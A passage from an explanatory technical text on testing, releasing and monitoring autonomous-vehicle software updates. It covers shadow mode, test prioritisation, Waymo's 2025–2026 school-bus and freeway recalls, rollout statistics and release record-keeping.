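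### Replay, simulation and shadow mode

Log replay is the cheapest way to look for unknown regressions. The new software processes recordings from the fleet, and engineers examine where its outputs differ from the deployed version's. The recordings contain real sensor data, including the effects of dirt and glare, and a data centre can replay far more miles than a test fleet could drive.

The other vehicles in a recording can't react to what the new version does. Suppose the real car drove at 10 metres per second with another car 15 metres behind it, travelling at the same speed. If the new version would have slowed to 5 metres per second, the recorded car would pass through its position three seconds later. A real driver would probably have braked. Replay is therefore good for comparing what two versions detect, predict and plan at the same moment, but it becomes unreliable as soon as their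 paths separate.

In closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles respond to what the model does, so engineers can see the consequences of its decisions. They can also test situations too dangerous to stage in real life. The results are only as realistic as the simulated sensors and road users, which the company has to check against real drives.

In shadow mode, the new model runs on the fleet's vehicles while the deployed version drives. This tests the new model in current roadworks and weather. The model must also produce its outputs in time on the car's own computer, so one that did well in the data centre will still fail if it is too slow.

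In shadow mode the old version drives while the new one only plans, so the log shows where they disagree but not what would have happened had the new version been driving. If the new version would have braked, the old one didn't, and nothing happened, either may have been right. Shadow mode also can't show how small errors build up. Suppose the new version would pass parked cars at half a metre and the old one leaves a metre and a half. At each moment the new version plans to move slightly closer, but the old version keeps the car a metre and a half away, and the next plan starts from there. The log records many small disagreements but not the close pass they would have led to.

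There can also be too many disagreements for people to review. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. If two versions differed noticeably once every 100 miles, the fleet would log 20,000 disagreements a week. Software has to pick out the serious ones with rules such as "planned to move while a stop arm was out", and people should check a random sample of the rest in case the rules miss a serious one.

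All three methods can miss faults that involve hardware or people. After changing any component, the company still needs to test the whole system, including the brakes, the computer and the remote staff who answer the car's questions.

### Choosing tests when time is short

Running every test takes time, and a company repairing a dangerous fault may want to release the repair within days. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a way to choose which tests to run first. (CPSs are cyber-physical systems, machines that software controls.) The team, which includes engineers from General Motors, simulated adaptive cruise control and lane keeping on seven vehicles, from city cars to a pickup truck, in 22 driving scenarios. The original software passed all 224 resulting tests.

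Their method, called CRISP, orders the tests for an updated version by how narrowly the old version passed them. The cruise control had to stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front, so if the gap shrank to 25 metres in one test and 50 in another, the margins are 5 and 30 metres. CRISP runs the tests with the smallest margins first, on the theory that the updated version is most likely to fail them.

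CRISP can also skip tests to save more time. If the seven vehicles had similar margins on the same road, it runs only the vehicle with the smallest margin and assumes that the others would get the same result. On the simulated Pacific Coast Highway, the margins differed by only 0.94, so with a threshold of 5, CRISP ran only the pickup truck.

Bombarda and colleagues tried five updates, each of which made some tests fail. The table gives the results at the highest threshold, which leaves one vehicle per road. The numbers of missed failures are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

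| Update | Failures among the component's tests | Failures missed | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control can use only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 7 | 4.0 of 14.9 |
| Cruise control follows at 10 metres instead of 20 and brakes less strongly | 23 of 133 | 1 | 4.0 of 14.9 |
| Lane keeping can use only 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | 6 | 2.9 of 9.5 |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 17 | 2.9 of 9.5 |
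| Lane keeping responds to a tenth of the road's curvature ahead | 7 of 91 | 0 | 2.9 of 9.5 |

In the fourth update, CRISP saved less than three hours and missed 68% of the failures. The old margins gave no sign of this, and an engineer can't know in advance whether a new update will behave like the fourth or the fifth. Lower thresholds missed fewer failures but also saved less time.

Reordering the tests to find failures earlier is safer than leaving some out, provided the company eventually runs them all. CRISP needed three tests on average to find the first failure, compared with 5.3 in random order. A rival method that looks for sudden jumps in the output signals needed 1.6, although CRISP was better on average at finding the rest of the failures early. All these numbers are low because the updates broke between 8% and 36% of the tests. With 30 regressions among 10,000 scenarios, a random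 order would take about 320 tests to find the first one.

The software in the study was also conventional control software. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in many unrelated situations at once, so the old margins may be a poorer guide. Bombarda and colleagues counted failures only among the tests for the component that each update changed. This saves time, but it assumes that a change to one component won't cause a failure in another, which proved false for Waymo's software in 2025.

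### The Waymo school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo gives its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report safety defects.

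Waymo's software has a feature for staying out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the unchanged feature then made the car move on.

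| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| September 22 | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it |
| September 25 to November 14 | Waymo receives 12 citations that it links to this behaviour |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
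| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix, a repair outside the normal release schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | The hotfix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

The hotfix makes staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo reports no collisions related to the behaviour.

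A test of the prediction component alone could easily have missed the fault. Waymo's recall report gives no scores for the new prediction method, but a method can have a lower average displacement error than its predecessor and still lead the planner to a wrong conclusion about a parked bus. Tests of the priority-vehicle feature could also have missed the fault if engineers ran them with the old predictions. Only a test of the complete driving software, with a stopped school bus and a rule that the car must wait, would check the new predictions and the priority-vehicle feature together. Waymo doesn't list the tests that the August release passed, so it is unclear whether the company had no such test or had one that didn't trigger the behaviour.

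Choosing tests by margin would probably have made things worse. The old version had a large margin when it waited behind a bus, so that scenario would have been near the bottom of the list. A severity scale based only on collisions would also have ranked the new behaviour as minor, because no car hit anyone.

Waymo doesn't say in the report whether the change in prediction came from automated training, engineers or both. The case shows what tests of a single component can miss, but it is not evidence that automation caused the fault.

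### How rare the failure was

When federal accident investigators opened their own inquiry in January 2026, Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). If there were also 3,000 encounters a week the previous autumn, the 12 citations came from about 21,000 encounters, or one citation per 1,800 encounters or so. The real failure rate was higher, since police and cameras don't catch every car, and the first known event led to no citation.

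At one failure in 1,800 encounters, a random sample of 500 would contain no failure about three times in four. Shadow mode on the whole fleet would have had a better chance of catching one. At 3,000 encounters a week, the fleet would have reached the roughly 5,400 needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure in less than two weeks. The old version would have waited at the bus while the new one planned to drive on, and a rule about stop arms would have flagged the difference. Staged scenarios can find the failure even faster if engineers think of the right combination of bus and traffic.

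A staged test can also give false reassurance. The Austin Independent School District in Texas had recorded many of the violations with cameras on its buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses of different makes for four hours in early December, after the hotfix, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. If the failure rate was still one in 1,800, there was about a 90% chance that even 200 encounters during the test would have produced no failures.

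### Violations with other causes

The new prediction method may not explain all the violations, even those before the hotfix. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in Atlanta since May, and any before August 20 must have had another cause. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus and turned left around it while children were getting off. That doesn't closely resemble a car that waits and then moves because its software determines that it is in the way.

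The evidence from just after the hotfix is also mixed. On November 20, the Austin district complained of five violations since November 5, when Waymo had told it that updates were in place. But the hotfix didn't reach the last cars until November 17, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software. By mid-January, two months after the rollout ended, the district's total had risen from 19 to 24, and the delay can't explain violations that late.

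The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, published preliminary findings on one of the later cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car met an oncoming school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026, and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the employee answered. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

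Here the software stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. A perfect prediction model would not have prevented that, and neither would a test that leaves out the remote staff or assumes they are always right. A whole-system test should include wrong and late answers from remote staff. If the car's cameras show flashing red lights, engineers can require the car to wait or ask a second person before it accepts a "No". Testing the remote staff on clips whose answers the company already knows would show how often they are wrong.

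The January case also needs its own entry in the scenario library. On video it looks like the previous autumn's failures, in which the car stopped for a bus and then drove on. But the hotfix changed how the car weighs blocking another vehicle, not how it treats an answer from a person. A company that files incidents by what the car did, instead of why, could mistakenly consider both problems fixed.

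### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, a year after the hotfix, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The agency is also trying to find out what caused these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March.

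Both statements can be true, and neither gives a failure rate. The faulty release was on most of the fleet for only about two months before the hotfix, and the period since then is much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 12 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next four. Most incidents would have come after the hotfix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 6 to 3.75. The actual split is unknown because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

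An absence of citations is weaker evidence than an absence of violations, particularly in districts without cameras on their buses. Citations could also be absent either because later updates fixed the remaining causes or because Waymo improved how its remote staff answer questions.

To judge the repair, investigators need the number of violations per encounter for each software version, sorted by cause. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of this, including the software version in every incident, the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus, and the role of remote staff. With those figures, the agency could compare the versions from before and after the hotfix, much as engineers compare versions before a release. The request does not establish that the repair failed, and NHTSA has not yet said what caused the later incidents.

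## Releasing an update to the fleet and watching it

A version that does better than its predecessor in every comparison can still contain a fault that no test triggered. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one misreads a row of traffic cones, the next will probably do the same, whereas a human driver will usually read the cones correctly even if the driver ahead did not. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

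Shared software also lets the company correct every car, or keep them all away from a particular place, once it knows about a fault. A release procedure should therefore limit how many cars carry a new fault before anyone notices it, and shorten the time between the first failure and the response.

### Releasing in stages

Before any car gets the update, the company writes down its entry criteria. These include the test results the version needs, the known problems that engineers must resolve first, and proof that the version they tested is exactly the one they are about to install. A named person or board then approves or refuses the release. The update goes out in stages:

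1. Test drivers take the new version onto public roads, ready to take over.
2. A small first group, perhaps 5% of the fleet, runs it in normal service. The company picks these cars at random within each city, so that they meet the same weather, traffic and roadworks as the rest.
3. The company widens the group in steps, for example to a quarter of the fleet, then half, then all of it. It waits at each step until the cars have driven enough to reveal the faults it is looking for.

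Stop rules determine when a rollout must pause. Some apply to a single event, such as a collision the car helped cause or a drive into a closed lane. Others apply to counts, such as 15 cases of harsh braking where the old version would have had nine. The company should write these rules in advance, as with the severity scale for regressions.

Software can pause a rollout without human approval, since a needless pause only delays the update. A person should decide whether to resume, because that requires finding out what went wrong and whether it could happen again.

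### How Waymo approves a release

The most detailed public account of such a decision comes from Waymo. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that the company uses to review a version before deployment:

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and the measures against them |
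| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car compares with a reference driver, such as a model of an alert human, when another road user causes a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
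| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and rates of violations per mile or per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
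| Risk management | Known risks that remain above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new risks on the road and leads to action |

At Waymo, people make decisions at three levels. Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or refuses the release. The board also approves the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each evaluation begins.

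The board can approve an update with limits. It can exclude driving conditions such as dense fog, schedule the rollout, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. A mileage cap limits how much harm a wrong prediction can do, though it doesn't make the software safer per mile.

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, because they argue that the industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. An outsider can therefore see who decides whether to release a version and what they look at, but not how good the version has to be.

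The board weighs the twelve criteria together rather than requiring a pass on each one. No criterion formally outranks another, although single events have blocked deployments in the past. This lets experienced people act on a problem that no rule anticipated, but good collision figures could also offset a poor result on, say, traffic rules. Fixed limits for the most serious failures would prevent that.

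It is also unclear which updates get the full review. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies it before any major advancement, including "safety-relevant software updates". Someone has to decide which updates are relevant to safety, and that decision matters because a retrained prediction model can change how a car behaves behind a school bus.

### What failure-free miles prove

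Once the update is on the road, the company can count failures directly. The rule of three, the formula for a label audit that finds no errors, also works for miles driven without a failure. If failures happen independently and at a steady average rate, a company that sees none in $n$ miles can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$ per mile. For three million miles, that upper bound is about one failure per million miles.

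In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to road deaths. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

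Fleets are much larger now. In late 2025, Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars drove about two million miles a week. In November 2026, its driverless fleet had 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If each car still drives as much, the fleet covers about three million miles a week. The table combines this estimate with the mileages from Kalra and Paddock.

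| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles (21 months) | 3.9 million (9 days) | 1.6 million (4 days) |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (56 years) | 125 million (10 months) | 51 million (4 months) |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (70 years) | 161 million (1 year) | 65 million (5 months) |

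These times assume that the software stays the same throughout. If each version instead drives for eight weeks before the next one replaces it, it will cover 24 million miles. Even if nobody dies in those miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than 11 times the human rate.

Injuries are common enough for the company to learn more from them. The whole fleet can drive 8.2 million miles in three weeks, and at the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, it would have about six injuries over that distance. If a version has two or fewer, its rate is probably below the human one. The comparison is rough, because the human figure covers all American roads and vehicles, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that a quarter of injuries go unreported.

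### Noticing a doubled failure rate

The people watching a rollout also need to know whether the new version is worse than the old one, even if both are safer than human drivers. Suppose the old version had one serious near miss per 100,000 miles and the new one has two. The company waits until the first group has driven 900,000 miles, a distance over which the old version would average nine serious near misses. It stops the rollout if there are 15 or more.

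Such counts follow a Poisson distribution. If the rate has not changed, the chance of 15 or more events, and so of a false alarm, is about 4%. If the rate has doubled, the average is 18 and the chance of an alarm is 79%. The same rule works for other kinds of event, provided the first group drives far enough to expect about nine of them at the old rate. Rarer events therefore need more miles.

| Old rate | Miles needed | Time for 5% of the fleet | Time for the whole fleet |
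|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 miles | 90,000 | 4 days | 5 hours |
| One per 100,000 miles | 900,000 | 6 weeks | 2 days |
| One per million miles | 9 million | 60 weeks | 3 weeks |
| One per 100 million miles | 900 million | 115 years | 6 years |

Within days of releasing an update to a first group of vehicles, the company can detect a doubling of hard braking, but not a doubling of serious crashes, which are rarer. To assess crash risk, it has to rely on more frequent warning signs, such as hard braking or small gaps to other vehicles.

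Large increases are much easier to detect. If the rate rises tenfold, the company needs only enough miles to expect 0.3 events at the old rate, and it can set the alarm to go off at the second event. This catches the increase 80% of the time and gives a false alarm less than 4% of the time. For an event that used to happen once per million miles, the test takes 300,000 miles, which a 5% group drives in two weeks.

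Miles are a poor measure of exposure when a fault appears only in particular situations. The school-bus fault of 2025 caused roughly one known failure per 1,800 encounters. A first group of 5% of the fleet would have met about 150 stopped school buses a week, so it would have needed about 36 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If an update changes how the car treats buses or cones, the company should send the first group where they are found and count encounters instead of miles.

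The old version's historical rate can also be a misleading baseline. If the new version goes out in the first icy week of winter, near misses will rise whatever the software does. Comparing the first group with cars that still run the old version in the same cities on the same days is safer. Checking the count every day also produces more false alarms than the 4% above, because each check gives random variation another opportunity to push the count over the limit. The company can raise the limit or accept some unnecessary pauses.

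### What carries over from the old version

Few releases replace all the software, so the previous version's driving data still seems worth using. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo's review uses data from earlier approved configurations if they "remain behaviorally relevant", along with tests of the new one. How much Waymo relies on the old data depends partly on how much has changed.

Engineers have long used knowledge of an old mechanical part to assess a similar new one, but doing this for software is harder, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues discuss in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). Their paper presents a Bayesian method for software, which starts from prior beliefs about the old and new systems and updates them with evidence. The method needs little prior knowledge and, according to Littlewood and colleagues, is guaranteed to give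 a conservative answer.

A simple calculation illustrates this kind of reasoning. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that the old version has less than one serious failure per million miles. From their tests, they are also 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The new version can exceed the limit only if the old one exceeded it or the new one is worse. The chance of this is at most 5% plus 10%, so they can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the limit:

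$$P(\text{new} \le \lambda_{\max}) \;\ge\; P(\text{old} \le \lambda_{\max}) + P(\text{new} \le \text{old}) - 1$$

The update somewhat reduces confidence that the failure rate is within the limit, even though the engineers think the new version is probably better. Without further assumptions, miles driven without a failure may not restore that confidence. If the true failure rate could be just above or just below the limit, a failure-free record is almost equally likely in both cases, so it barely helps distinguish between them.

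Assessing a new version as if it were the old one can make engineers too confident, even if they are certain that the new version is better. Suppose they think the old version is equally likely to be good, with one failure per ten million miles, or bad, with one per 100,000. The new version then drives a million miles without a failure. A bad old version would almost never drive that far without failing, so if they apply the same odds to the new version, they will conclude that it is good.

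But the update may have turned a bad version into a mediocre one, with one failure per million miles. A mediocre version has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, compared with 90% for a good one. After the test, the chance that the new version is mediocre is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.90), or about 29%. Such an update makes the software safer, but it also removes the frequent failures that would have revealed a bad version in testing.

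A claim that an update is "no worse" than the previous version also has to specify the type of failure and the driving conditions. Experience on city streets provides little evidence about performance on freeways, however similar the two versions are.

### Crash records that pool many versions

Published safety figures usually combine the miles of many versions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles. If the comparison with human drivers is fair, this record is good evidence that the service as a whole has been safer than human driving, but much weaker evidence about the safety of the latest release.

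Suppose earlier versions drove 190 million miles with one injury crash per million, and the newest version has driven 10 million miles with two per million. Together they had 210 injury crashes in 200 million miles, or 1.05 per million. The published rate has risen by 5%, although the cars now on the road have injury crashes twice as often as before.

The record is more informative if performance has held steady or improved from one version to the next. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the newspaper's analysis of federal data found Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. That makes performance less likely to worsen suddenly, but a falling overall rate can hide a rise in one type of failure. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways only in November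 2025, so older miles from that state provide almost no evidence of how its cars handle a closed freeway lane.

A company could publish the number of crashes and miles driven for each software version and type of road. The figures for a single version would have wide margins of error, but readers could see whether the latest releases differ from earlier ones.

### Rollback and limits on where cars may drive

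If an update is faulty, the quickest fix may be to reinstall the previous version. In October 2021, some Teslas gave false collision warnings and braked for no reason after receiving version 10.3 of FSD Beta, the test version of the company's driver-assistance software. Tesla withdrew the update within about a day and temporarily returned testers to version 10.2.

For a rollback to work, the old version must still run with the current maps, sensors and other software, and it must not have the same fault or a worse one. The company should test the rollback before each release, including for cars that are parked or offline when the update goes out.

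Rolling back an update doesn't remove a fault that earlier versions also have, so the company has to keep its cars out of the situations that cause it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40-mph limit on April 20, 2026, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving where there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report on May 6.

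A restriction can take effect within hours because engineers don't have to retrain or retest a model. But it only works if the company knows where the danger will be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. The April limits either didn't cover those streets or didn't keep the cars out of them.

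### The freeway construction-zone recalls

Waymo's problems with closed freeway lanes in 2026 led to restrictions, a software update and then more restrictions. The amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on July 2, covers the first part of this timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars in Phoenix pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
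| April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee starts to review these events, and then restricts freeway driving |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| May 19 | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving until engineers find and address the causes |
| June 1 | The Safety Board reviews the problem and asks for more information |
| June 8 | The Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
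| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs the software update |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| November 9 | Three more do so |
| November 11 | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
| November 19 | Waymo files two more recalls |

The first recall report gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

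People made the main decisions. The committee restricted driving within a day of the May events, and the Safety Board took another three weeks to decide on a recall. That order makes sense because the restrictions kept the cars out of the dangerous situation while the board gathered evidence. The April restrictions were less successful because Waymo lifted them once it had better procedures for freeway closures, and those procedures did not prevent the entries in May.

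The 13 entries also show why counting cars can mislead. They happened over 38 days but fell on just three dates, probably because several cars met the same closure. If each date counts as one event, nine days of normal freeway driving after a repair would pass without an entry about half the time, even if the repair had not worked. The company would need about 38 clean days to reduce that chance to 5%. If the 13 entries were treated as independent, nine days would contain about three on average, and nine clean days would seem to be enough.

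The problem recurred in autumn on a similar scale. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 entries in about 40 days from October 1. The last three came on November 9, three days after Waymo narrowed its operating scope to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. So neither the software update nor the first restriction in November ended the problem.

The June update may have helped even though Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in autumn, compared with 13 times in spring. Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars passed in either period, and they may have passed more in autumn because, as Engadget reports, the company expanded its service area in California in August. The autumn count also starts on October 1, so it doesn't show whether the cars avoided closed lanes over the summer. If they did, a later software release or a new kind of closure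 may have caused the entries to resume. Otherwise, the update may never have worked well enough.

### California's freeway ban

Two incidents led directly to the ban. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on November 5. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

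One of the two recalls that followed covers closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the repair when it announced the recall. The other covers junctions where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a car that stopped when an officer signalled it to on May 8. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle.

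Waymo began installing an update for the hand-signal problem in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished updating the fleet on November 6. Until then, cars without the update could still encounter the same situation, so the company needed either a temporary restriction or a reason to think the risk was acceptable.

The DMV's ban will remain until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. CBS News reports that Waymo has to provide evidence about construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and the agency will then decide whether driverless cars can return to the freeways. The DMV's public statements don't include a required number of tests or a maximum failure rate.

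By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it encounters. It can collect some of these in its continuing freeway tests, which have trained specialists behind the wheel. The tests need to vary in layout, lighting and traffic, and to include missing or displaced cones, because repeated passes of the same row of cones are not independent. If a specialist takes over before the car reaches a closed lane, engineers have to work out what the car would have done and count the encounter as a failure if it would have driven in.

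## Keeping records and satisfying regulators

The kind of evidence California's DMV wants from Waymo applies to a particular software version, so the company needs records of what went into that version, which tests it passed and which cars run it. These linked records are the release's lineage. Engineers need them as much as regulators do, because several models may have learned from the same faulty labels.

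### What to store for each release

The records are good enough if an outside engineer could use them to work out how a release was produced, without asking the people who built it.

| Record | What it should contain | What an outsider can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | An identifier for every recording, with the car, date, place and sensor calibration | Which driving the model learned from |
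| Auto-labeller | Its version, its settings and its own training data | Which software could have made a wrong label |
| Label batches | The labels, the recordings they cover, audit results and human corrections | Whether anyone checked the labels, and how |
| Feature code | The exact version of the programs that turn logs into model inputs | Whether the training inputs matched those on the car |
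| Training | Code, software libraries, type of hardware, random seeds and the finished model | How the training ran |
| Tuning search | The scoring rule and every trial, including failed ones | How far luck may have helped the winner |
| Tests | Test sets, results for each scenario, simulator version and earlier uses of each set | What the company knew about the release |
| Approvals | Names, dates, the evidence reviewers saw, their objections and any limits they set | Who accepted which risk |
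| Vehicles | Which cars received the release, and when each one installed and removed it | Where a fault is now |

Sensor recordings take up by far the most space, and a company can't keep them all forever. Privacy law may also require it to delete images of people. It should at least keep the recordings used in its test sets and label audits, along with those of incidents. It should also log what it deletes, so that an investigator who follows an identifier to a missing file can tell why it is missing.

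Research on such records has paid little attention to labels. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations monitor and document machine learning in use. They report that none of the studies mainly about traceability dealt with data labelling or feature engineering, though they describe one system, LIFEDATA, that stores each version of a dataset with the labelling work and who did it. They also cite an analysis of 85 open-source projects, whose developers mostly logged training scores and settings and rarely logged results for particular groups. The equivalent in driving would be storing the overall miss rate but not the rate for distant pedestrians. Car companies may keep better records because, unlike open-source projects, they answer to vehicle regulators.

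### Hashes and tamper-evident logs

An outsider also needs to know that nobody has changed the records since they were made. A cryptographic hash function helps by turning a file of any size into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but moving a single box in a label file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A company can therefore store the hash of the model it approved and compare it with the hash of the file on any car.

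A Merkle tree lets a single hash cover a large collection of files. For a batch of a million label files, software hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, is left. A change to any file changes the root. An auditor who has kept only the root can confirm that a particular file belongs to the batch if given the file and 20 other hashes, because reducing a million hashes to one takes 20 rounds of pairing and the check needs one hash from each round.

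To protect a log of events, software includes the previous entry's hash in each new one. If $H$ is the hash function and $h_{k-1}$ the hash of the previous entry, then

$$h_k = H(\text{entry}_k,\; h_{k-1})$$

Suppose a log has 100 entries and someone changes a failed audit in entry 40 to a pass. The hash of entry 40 no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But the person could recalculate all 61 hashes in less than a second. The change would then be detectable only if someone else already had a copy of one of the original 61.

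Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that put the root on a blockchain for this reason. Sending the latest hash to an auditor or regulator every day is also enough. Nirujan and colleagues further describe release gates that automatically block a model when a required record is missing, so engineers can't leave the paperwork until later.

None of this shows that a record was correct when it was made. If the auto-labeller missed a pedestrian, the label file will still match its hash, because the hash can only be used to detect changes made after it was computed.

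### Why retraining may not reproduce a model

Training a model again with the same data, code and settings often produces a different model, even with the same random seeds, which are the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

Repeating a training run can produce a different model, and one reason is rounding. A computer that keeps only four digits rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, so adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. The chips that train neural networks split a sum among thousands of small processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so after a million steps two runs can produce models that differ on whether a borderline case is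 a pedestrian.

New hardware or an updated software library can also change the result of a training run. Engineers can force a fixed order of calculation, but this slows training and usually works only on the same hardware with the same libraries. Some tuning methods make results even harder to reproduce. In population-based training, for instance, the outcome can depend on how far each machine has got when the software compares the networks.

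The company therefore has to store the finished model itself. To investigate a failure, engineers should run the stored model on the car's recording, because a retrained copy may not make the same mistake.

Retraining is still a useful check on the records. Suppose the released model misses 2.4% of pedestrians in a test. If five retrained copies miss between 2.2% and 2.7%, the records are probably complete. If all five miss about 4%, the records are missing something important, such as a label batch or a setting that someone changed by hand.

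### From one failure to a faulty label batch

In this invented case, a driverless car running release 42 passes within half a metre of a road worker crouching beside a cone. Nobody is hurt. The investigation goes backwards from the car:

1. The vehicle records show that the car installed release 42 nine days earlier. The hash of its model file matches the approved one, which rules out a faulty installation.
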